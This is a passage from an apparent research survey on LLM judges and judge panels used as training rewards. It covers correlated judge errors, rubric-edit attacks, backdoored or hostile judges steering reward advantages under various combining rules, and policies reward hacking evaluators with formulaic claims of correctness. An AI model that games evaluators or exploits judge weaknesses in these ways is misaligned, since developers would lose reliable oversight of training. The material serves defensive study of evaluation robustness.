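All the judges in the study were open models, well behind the best systems of late 2026, and the largest losses occurred with a judge of only 14 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have tried the attack on a stronger judge. *When Rubrics Backfire*, an abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports the same effect under the same name and the same 27.9-point loss, so it probably describes these experiments rather than a replication.

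Work on honest rewording gives some indication of what to expect from edits meant to shift a judge's preferences. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent complied with a written safety policy. They reworded the policy in ways that three human annotators certified as equivalent. For four inexpensive commercial judges, the share of verdicts that changed was up to 9.1 percentage points higher than when the same prompt was rerun. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, it was no higher.

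Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. The four smaller judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. They were following the policy they had been given. The edits in the drift study likewise change what the judge is told to value. A stronger judge may ignore accidental differences in phrasing but still follow a harmful instruction, so better judging would not necessarily protect against this attack.

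Strong judges can be sensitive to phrasing too. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of a judging prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, it classed between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek-V3's responses as harmful. Even among versions with the same structure and framing, the share varied by up to 20.1 points. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was right, but someone who wanted a lenient judge could have chosen a lenient version without changing the definition of harm. The problem also occurs outside safety. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four kinds of task and found that rewording the request reduced their consistency on all four, although only two of the reductions were large enough to matter in practice by its own threshold.

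*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), by contrast, suggests that judges can miss changes to a rubric. It reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench and kept the responses the same. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so errors in them may explain some of the failures. Still, a judge that overlooks a reversed criterion would presumably overlook some planted criteria too.

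The two findings are compatible. When a judge checks one response against one criterion, it may rely on its general impression of the response instead of the criterion. Two acceptable answers are often close in quality, so a modest change in priorities can determine which one a judge chooses. If this explanation is right, rubric edits are more dangerous in pairwise judging than in checklist scoring, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

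The attack also depended on the editor having labeled pairs from the target domain and seeing how a judge ruled on them. An employee might have both kinds of access, while an outside rubric vendor might have neither. Hiding the judge's output from rubric authors would remove only part of that advantage. Edits prepared on Gemma-3-12B also worked on DeepSeek-V3, so an author with a sample of the target domain could still prepare the edit on a substitute judge.

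## A nine-judge panel from seven model families

Panel designers mix model families because they expect separately trained models to make independent errors. Several studies from 2026 found that the models' errors overlap far more than the number of model developers would suggest.

### What nine votes are worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven developers: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges classified short texts and did not apply rubrics. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third dataset, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations.

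Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. On MNLI, the nine judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. Kohli then measured the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means that two judges err together no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The average over all 36 pairs was 0.39.

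A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into *effective votes*, the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. Suppose that $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair has correlation $\bar\rho$. The variance of their average error is $\frac{\sigma^2}{k}[1+(k-1)\bar\rho]$, while for $n$ independent judges it is $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

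$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.391, three judges provide 3/1.782 = 1.68 effective votes, five provide 5/2.564 = 1.95, and nine provide 9/4.128 = 2.18. Going from five judges to nine adds less than a quarter of a vote. As $k$ grows, the total approaches but never reaches 1/0.391, or about 2.56.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) came close to testing this limit. Li, Yu and Li ran 32 judges on the same three datasets and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli got from nine judges.

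Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the judges' answers did not help either, leaving Kohli's panel at 2.15 to 2.17 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94.

### The shortfall in accuracy

To see how much the overlap weakens the panel, Kohli simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently. The table compares the real panel with this simulation and with the most accurate single judge.

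| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes, nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel's vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Effective votes, ten human raters | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

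All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If judges with the same individual error rates made their mistakes independently, the expected error rate for unanimous answers would be about 0.02%. A developer who asks people to review only the items on which judges disagree would therefore miss many errors.

Some items are hard for everyone, which makes judges err together even if they have nothing else in common. The simulation allows for this by using separate error rates for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall, and a finer division into ten levels explained 13.5%. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what language models find hard, so shared training may not explain all of the rest. Some of the errors are also debatable, since on 22 of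 the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, no answer had the support of half the human raters.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed little of the shortfall. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a standard statistical method to estimate each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the shortfall on any dataset. A third rule, which gave less weight to judges with overlapping errors, closed 21% of it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. On AlphaNLI, it reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%.

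The human raters were much more independent, with effective votes that correspond to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. Kohli estimated these figures by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100, which treats the raters as interchangeable, so the figures do not describe any actual group of ten people.

### Judges from the same developer

Shared training within a developer doesn't seem to be the main cause of the overlap, because judges from different developers were correlated almost as strongly as judges from the same one. In Kohli's panel, the two OpenAI judges had a correlation of 0.44, as did the two Meta judges, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The three highest correlations were all between developers: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). The best judges also tend to fail on the same items. Keeping only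 the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, less than the average for seven judges chosen from the nine (2.09).

In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) found that the effect of a shared developer depends on the task. They had ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek decide whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a news summary is accurate. For each pair of judges they estimated a *coupling*, which measures how strongly one judge's yes goes with the other's after allowing for the right answer and each judge's own tendencies. In their model, a coupling of 0.4 means one judge's yes multiplies the odds of the other's yes by about 1.5. Couplings can't be used in the formula for effective votes because they aren't correlations.

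| Task | Within Anthropic | Within Meta | Within DeepSeek | Between developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Toxicity of a comment | 0.441 | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.296 |
| Accuracy of a summary | 0.316 | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.111 |

Whether two judges come from the same company matters a good deal for toxicity but hardly at all for relevance, where judges from different companies are almost as closely coupled as judges from the same one. For summaries, the Anthropic judges are closely coupled, but the two DeepSeek judges are slightly less coupled than judges from different companies. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that relevance has fairly objective answers, while each company's models apply their own standard for a good summary. A developer building a panel would therefore have to measure how closely the judges are coupled on its own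 task.

The overlap also tends to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Having the same developer raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

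### Newer judges and rubric grading

Kohli's judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, but newer ones do not appear to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Because the judges made so few errors, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68. Part of it may come from wrong labels in the benchmark, since good judges would all be marked wrong on those pairs.

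Adding five weaker, small open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised its effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%. Effective votes measure how much information the votes duplicate, so a panel can gain effective votes and still be less accurate than a smaller panel of better judges.

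None of these studies had judges apply a rubric, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) did. Its four judges were inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with human raters. For essays by language learners, agreement among the judges was 0.38 and agreement with people was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

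The rubrics may be part of the problem. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that this could happen if the human raters followed conventions that the rubric did not state. If so, a more explicit rubric might help more than adding another judge.

### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the mixed panel. It combined three small models from different companies (Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI) and compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The panel agreed better with people on three sets of factual questions and on a ranking of chatbots, at less than a seventh of the price.

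Kohli describes this as a comparison with the average judge, which a panel beats easily because it dilutes each member's quirks. The distinction between the average judge and the best one is important, but the description is not quite accurate, because Verga and colleagues also reported each member's results. The panel beat its best member on two of the three question sets and on the chatbot ranking. The margins on the question sets were small. On one, the panel's agreement with people was 0.763, compared with 0.749 for Haiku, its best member.

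The average judge is still a fair comparison for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than the expected accuracy of a judge picked at random. Finding the best judge takes human labels, and the best judge differed from one dataset to another.

Mixing developers also works better than asking one model repeatedly. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models that rated the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding sessions from 1 to 10. Averaging ratings from different models consistently beat averaging repeated ratings from one model. Repetition cancels a judge's random variation but not its general leniency or harshness, while the leanings of different models partly offset each other. Errors correlated at up to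 0.78 between some Claude models and 0.76 between two GPT models, but the Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern.

The gains over the best single judge were modest. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings, and adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this to 0.92. The cost per record roughly doubled, from $0.42 to $0.89. Another panel of three, also from different developers, cost $0.34, less than Opus alone. Apollo Research chose the best combinations on the same data it used to score them, which favors the panels. The reference ratings also came from other language models.

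*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a similar ordering for models that solve reasoning problems. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different models in the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Most of the drop comes from using a second model, even one from the same family.

Using judges from a second developer helps reduce favoritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested preferred answers from their own family. This bias matters most when the policy and the judge come from the same developer, as they often do in training.

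Selecting judges for more than their individual accuracy can improve a panel further. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with weaker but less redundant ones. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and a separate measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%, but they evaluated the panels on the same items they had used to choose the judges.

Better combining rules may also help more than Kohli's results suggest. Balasubramanian and colleagues used their couplings to discount votes that tend to agree. Compared with a weighted vote, this raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.2% for relevance, from 69.4% to 79.2% for toxicity and from 73.7% to 80.1% for summaries. They compared their rule with other voting rules, not with the best single judge, so these gains do not contradict Kohli's finding that one good judge can match a panel.

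### One tampered judge

All these studies measure unintentional errors, which judges share because they learned from similar text with similar methods. Tampering, however, may affect only one judge. The backdoor in Tong and colleagues' study came from one judge's training data, so a judge trained on other data should not react to the trigger. A panel may therefore protect better against a backdoor in one member than against a common bias. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have tested a panel with one backdoored judge.

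Suppose that three judges decide by majority whether a response meets a criterion. Each honest judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion 10% of the time, and the errors of any two honest judges have a correlation of 0.39. The third judge has a backdoor and credits every response that contains the trigger. The panel then gives undeserved credit whenever at least one of the two honest judges makes a mistake, which has probability

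$$2(0.1)-\left[0.1^2+0.39(0.1)(0.9)\right]\approx 0.155$$

On its own, the backdoored judge would give undeserved credit every time. The overlap between the honest judges' errors helps slightly, because fewer responses fool at least one of them when both make mistakes on the same responses. If their errors were independent, the rate of undeserved credit would be 19%.

Responses with the trigger still get more undeserved credit from the panel than they would without it, so training could slowly favor the trigger. The tampered judge's remaining influence also depends on how the panel combines its judgments, since averages, medians and vetoes treat an outlier differently from a majority vote.

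Effective votes can't be used to find the tampered judge, and their number can rise as the panel becomes less reliable. Three judges with a correlation of 0.39 have 1.68 effective votes. If one of them starts to answer at random, its errors no longer match the others', so the average correlation falls to 0.13 and the panel appears to have 2.38. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar effect when they altered reference labels to make a group of judges with the same bias wrong together on up to 20% of pairs. The panel's apparent effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while its majority decisions became less reliable.

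The protection disappears when the same tampering reaches most of the panel. An attacker could do this, for example, by corrupting a preference dataset that many companies train on.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is a second route. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) showed that a backdoor can pass from a teacher model to its student, even when the two were built on different developers' models. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) examines the same risk when the teacher gives feedback on the student's own answers. Two judges that learned from one compromised teacher could both respond to its trigger.

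Several judges can also come from a single supplier, and brand names do not always reveal it. Perplexity's Decider, another judge that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, so a panel with the Decider and a Qwen model would have two brands of judge that share an ancestor. A developer that rents all its judges through one cloud service also depends on a single company, because that company could alter every verdict. In a panel of three, anyone who controls two judges can decide every majority vote.

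Some attacks, such as editing a rubric, don't require access to any judge's training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges from several developers sometimes accepted answers with no real content.

Unusually similar errors can reveal a hidden connection between models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Comparing errors this way could help a developer avoid choosing near-duplicate judges for a panel, but it would reveal a shared backdoor only if the test questions happened to contain the trigger.

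## Judge panels used as the training reward

The panel studies described so far measured accuracy on a fixed set of responses. Once a panel's score becomes the reward, the policy moves toward whatever the panel overrates.

### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset, without using the correct answers. An evaluator model read each problem and solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". At first the model being trained served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the correct answers.

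With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had started to write formulaic solutions that included claims of correctness or repeated the final answer many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, and Mistral-Nemo, from Mistral and NVIDIA. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still fell late in training. The policy had again found templates that most evaluators accepted even though the math was wrong.

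Averaging logarithms gives a single low probability more influence than averaging the probabilities themselves would. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average probability is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.29. One very low probability should have cut the reward sharply, so the policy probably found text for which no evaluator gave "Yes" a very low probability.

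The evaluators were small models, one of them changed along with the policy, and none applied a rubric. Stronger judges might take longer to fail. But supplying some correct answers worked where the extra evaluators had failed, and it took far fewer resources. Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts used the policy as its only evaluator and put the correct answer into the evaluation prompt for 10% of the problems. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

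Research on *ensembles* of reward models, the older kind of grader fitted to human preferences, had reached a similar result. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combined five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pointed out that averaging the models' scores does not stop a policy from exploiting one faulty model, but using the lowest score does if at least one model doesn't overrate the response. In their reinforcement learning runs, using the lowest score reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

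Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models when each member was pretrained separately to make the ensemble more varied, but the members still shared some biases. About 8% of helpful answers in the human preference data were in list format, compared with about half of the model's answers after training on the ensemble. Researchers also disagreed on how to combine the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum worked worse than the other rules they tried, while *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) preferred the minimum to the average.

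### Panels in rubric training

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with pairs of judges, each of which read a whole rubric and gave one rating. When the reward was the average of the ratings from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, the policy scored 0.307 on HealthBench, between the results for Gemini alone (0.296) and DeepSeek alone (0.338). Averaging therefore only diluted the weaker judge's influence.

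Liu, Harrington and colleagues raised the score to 0.347 by ignoring the responses on which the judges disagreed most. They replaced the reward of each disputed response with the mean reward of the undisputed ones in its group, which makes its advantage zero. Their best result, 0.364, came from pairing DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini and also giving more weight to the judge with the more certain rating. The best single judge reached 0.339.

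However, the method is fragile. On a subset of the medical prompts, dropping responses whose ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale gave a score of 0.330. Raising the threshold to 35% lowered the score to 0.273, below the 0.314 scored without dropping responses. When the judges gave plain whole-number ratings, the DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini pair scored 0.295 even with dropping, worse than either judge alone. On science questions, the best pair's gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

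*EvoLM* (2026) compared five ways of combining five small judges, and all of them led to a weaker policy (66.2% to 67.7%) than a single judge did (69.3%). The suggested cause is that the judges used the scoring scale differently, so averaging their scores scrambled the order of the responses.

Dropping disputed responses can't remove errors that the judges agree on, which can do a lot of damage. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two policies, based on Qwen and Llama models, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Each policy earned 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

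Before training, the policy correctly answered only twelve of the 750 training questions about capitals of former states. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of these answers. After training on the vote, the two policies refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known before, on questions outside the training set. Single judges of the same strictness had led the Qwen policy to refuse 53% to 82% and the Llama policy 89% to 98%, so the panel gave no real protection.

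Part of the loss comes from strictness alone. When Yue and Vance added random rejections to an answer key until the policies trained on it abstained as often as the panel-trained ones, the losses were 19% and 50%. The rest comes from the judges rejecting the same correct answers. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. The policy had stopped answering most questions in one category, but this did not show in overall accuracy or the overall rate of "I don't know".

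### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why panels fail in this way. In the simplest version of their analysis, judge $j$ gives a response the score

$$r_j=q+c+u_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is an error of judge $j$ alone. If the individual errors are independent and equally variable, the average error of $J$ judges has the variance

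$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first, which is also why the effective number of votes levels off as a panel grows.

Disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores around their average, depends on a different part of the error. Both $q$ and $c$ raise or lower every score by the same amount, so they drop out when the average is subtracted. The expected disagreement is

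$$\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

If every judge overrates a response by 0.3, the error causes no disagreement. Judges can also disagree a lot without much harm, since averaging cancels most of their individual errors. A developer who watches for disagreement will therefore mainly find the errors that the panel already reduces.

No statistic computed only from the judges' scores can detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges give a response 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Its quality might be close to 0.8, or it might be 0.5 with every judge about 0.3 too generous. In general, adding any amount $h$ to the quality of a response and subtracting $h$ from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as a checkable answer or a human label.

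If a developer compares a panel with one imperfect outside reference, the reference's mistakes appear in every judge's measured error and look like errors the judges share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the average error had a true variance of 0.625, but one noisy reference gave an estimate of 1.626. Using two references with independent errors gave 0.623. Such references are hard to find in practice. On open-ended prompts, the scores of two reward models from different families had a correlation of −0.21.

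Selection then magnifies whatever error survives averaging. If somebody generates $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the choice favors good responses but also lucky errors. Let $v$ be the variance of the panel's average error. Provided that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the score of the chosen response exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

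$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

This leaves out any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, because such an error cannot affect the choice. The table shows the limit when each judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kohli measured the correlation of 0.39 for nine judges.

| Panel | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
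| Nine judges, error correlation 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Nine correlated judges choosing from 256 responses have about the same limit as one judge choosing from 16. Choosing from more responses can therefore cancel the benefit of a larger panel.

These are upper limits, not predictions. GRPO does not simply keep the best response, but a long training run has a similar effect to searching through many candidates. The formula does not cover cases where training leads the policy to responses that the judges score with larger errors than before. This may have happened in the late collapse with four evaluators.

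Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models by having them choose the best of 32 answers to each math problem. Averaging the scores of five reward models led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model. None of the alternatives they tried, including taking the minimum score and penalizing disagreement, clearly did better than the plain average. The test was weak, though, because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, and none of the five reward models was compromised.

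### One hostile judge among three

A plain average of the judges' scores is a poor choice when someone controls one judge. Suppose a policy writes four responses, A to D. Two honest judges give each response 0.6, while a hostile judge gives A 1 and the others 0. The averages are 0.73 for A and 0.40 for the rest. Group standardization turns these into advantages of +1.73 for A and −0.58 for B, C and D.

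The hostile judge would have produced exactly the same advantages alone. If $h_i$ is its score for response $i$, the average is $(1.2+h_i)/3$. Subtracting the group mean removes the 1.2, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 3:

$$A_i=\frac{(h_i-\bar h)/3}{\operatorname{std}(h)/3}=\frac{h_i-\bar h}{\operatorname{std}(h)}$$

Adding more honest judges would not help as long as each gave all four responses the same score.

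The attack can work even when both honest judges consider A the worst response. If they give A to D scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, A still gets an advantage of +1.68 because the hostile judge's scores vary much more than theirs. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training models to turn music into programs, describes the same problem for rewards with several components. If the components are added up before standardization, the one with the highest variance can dominate.

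The next table shows A's advantage under six combining rules. The hostile judge always gives A a 1 and the others a 0, while the honest judges' scores vary by column.

| Combining rule | Both honest judges give 0.6 | One always gives 0.5, the other 0.7 | Both rank A worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.68 |
| Median | 0 | +1.73 | −1.41 |
| Median after centering each judge | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
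| Average of separately standardized scores | +0.58 | +0.58 | −0.37 |
| Minimum | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Average, dropping responses with a spread above 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The median and separate standardization

With three judges, if both honest judges give every response 0.6, the median is 0.6 whatever the hostile judge does. But if one honest judge is stricter and gives every response 0.5 while the other gives 0.7, the hostile judge's score determines which of the two is the median. Scoring A at 1 makes its median 0.7, and scoring the other responses at 0 makes their medians 0.5, which restores A's full advantage of +1.73.

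Eisenstein and colleagues had encountered a related problem. Reward models trained on comparisons can each add an arbitrary constant to all their scores for a prompt, which makes the median and minimum across models meaningless. A panel can fix this by subtracting each judge's mean score for the group from that judge's scores. The two honest judges then give every response a 0, so the median is also 0 for every response.

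Centering does not remove small random differences. Suppose one honest judge gives 0.61, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.59, and the other gives 0.59, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.61. Their means are equal, so centering does not affect how their scores compare. The hostile judge can still make the median 0.61 for A and 0.59 for the rest, and standardization turns this 0.02 difference into the usual +1.73 and −0.58. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum divisor. With a minimum of 0.1, A's advantage is only +0.15. However, real but small differences in quality also count for less.

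Separate standardization also limits each judge's influence. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed it for training with several rewards at once, such as correctness and format. Applied to a panel, the method standardizes each judge's scores within the group before averaging them. The indifferent honest judges contribute 0 and the hostile one +1.73, so A's advantage is a third of that, +0.58. The hostile judge no longer gains influence by giving extreme scores, and two honest judges who both rank A worst can outweigh it.

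Rescaling the combined advantages afterwards can undo this protection. GDPO's final step standardizes them across the whole batch of prompts. If every prompt in the batch resembled the example, this step would bring A's advantage back to +1.73. Standardizing each judge's scores separately also enlarges one judge's small, meaningless differences to the same size as another judge's strong preferences. And an advantage of +0.58 still reinforces A whenever the honest judges have no preference, so the rule may only delay the damage.

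Some training methods, including the one used for DeepSeek-V3.2, subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. A's advantage under the plain average is then +0.25, compared with +0.75 if the hostile judge scored alone. Averaging also cuts the hostile judge's influence to a third here, but a judge that uses the full scale still outweighs judges that use a narrower range. Rentschler and Roberts also left out the division, so the division can't have caused the collapse in their experiment.

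### Unanimity and dropped responses

A developer could instead require every judge to approve a response before it gets credit, or take the minimum if the scores are numerical. The hostile judge then cannot get credit for a bad response that an honest judge rejects.

But unanimity also lets a single judge block any reward. If the hostile judge gives no credit to B, C and D, only A has a positive score, and standardization then makes the other three scores negative. In the table this works even when both honest judges rank A worst. The hostile judge can also give all four responses 0, so that the policy learns nothing from the prompt. These attacks work by underrating responses, and the guarantee that Coste and colleagues describe protects only against judges that overrate them.

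Mistakes by uncompromised judges also add up when approval must be unanimous. If three judges each wrongly reject 10% of good responses, independently of one another, 27% of good responses get no credit. The lost capitals in the experiment by Yue and Vance show that a few wrong rejections can be enough to stop a model from giving a whole category of answers.

Dropping disputed responses works against the crude attack in the example, because the hostile judge's scores are so far from 0.6 that all four responses are dropped. A more careful attacker would give A 0.8 and the others 0.4. Every spread would then be 0.2, so no response would be dropped and A's advantage would again be +1.73. The attacker could also use extreme scores to stop the policy from learning on chosen subjects. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the rule may also discard a response because one judge has correctly noticed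 a safety problem that the other missed.

The centered median with a minimum denominator looks like the best of these rules against one hostile judge among three, but this comes from arithmetic on a single prompt, and training runs with a sabotaged judge might turn out differently. The choice of rule matters much less when the judges share an error. If all three overrate a response by 0.3, its average, median and minimum are all 0.3 too high, and the error creates no disagreement to trigger a drop.

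## Rubric dropout and rubrics that change during training

The judges on a panel usually apply the same rubric at every step, so a policy that learns a shortcut for satisfying a criterion earns the reward every time that criterion comes up. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so one shortcut can earn reward on thousands of prompts. Developers can reduce the reward from such shortcuts by leaving out criteria at random or by rewriting the rubric as the policy changes. In some experiments both methods reduce accidental reward hacking, but they offer much less protection against a planted criterion.

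### Training on a fixed rubric

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The rubrics averaged about 30 criteria for medical prompts and 27 for science prompts. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to held-out prompts. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, which makes it too expensive to grade every response during training.

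With a fixed rubric, the largest policy's scores from both judges rose at first. On HealthBench-Hard, the hardest part of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score was 21.5 points below its peak by step 600. Late in training, the science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

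If one judge were just stricter than the other, the two scores would still move in the same direction. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could have changed along with the policy's answers, but the repetitive answers suggest that quality did decline.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share $f$ of the criteria from each prompt's reward at each step, but always keeps at least three. If $m_j$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

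$$\tilde r(x,y;m)=\frac{\sum_{j} m_j\,w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} m_j\,w_j}$$

The judge still grades all the criteria in one call, so dropout needs no extra calls, and the developer can log the full score.

All 16 responses to a prompt share the same draw, because separate draws could give identical responses different scores. For Response 2 in the fever example, a draw that keeps warning signs, aspirin and plain wording, all of which the response satisfies, gives a score of 1. A draw that keeps dose, fluids and plain wording gives 3/11, or 0.27. If two copies of the response had separate draws, group standardization would treat this chance difference as a difference in quality.

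The table shows the stronger judge's average score, in percent, between steps 400 and 600.

| Prompts | Model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
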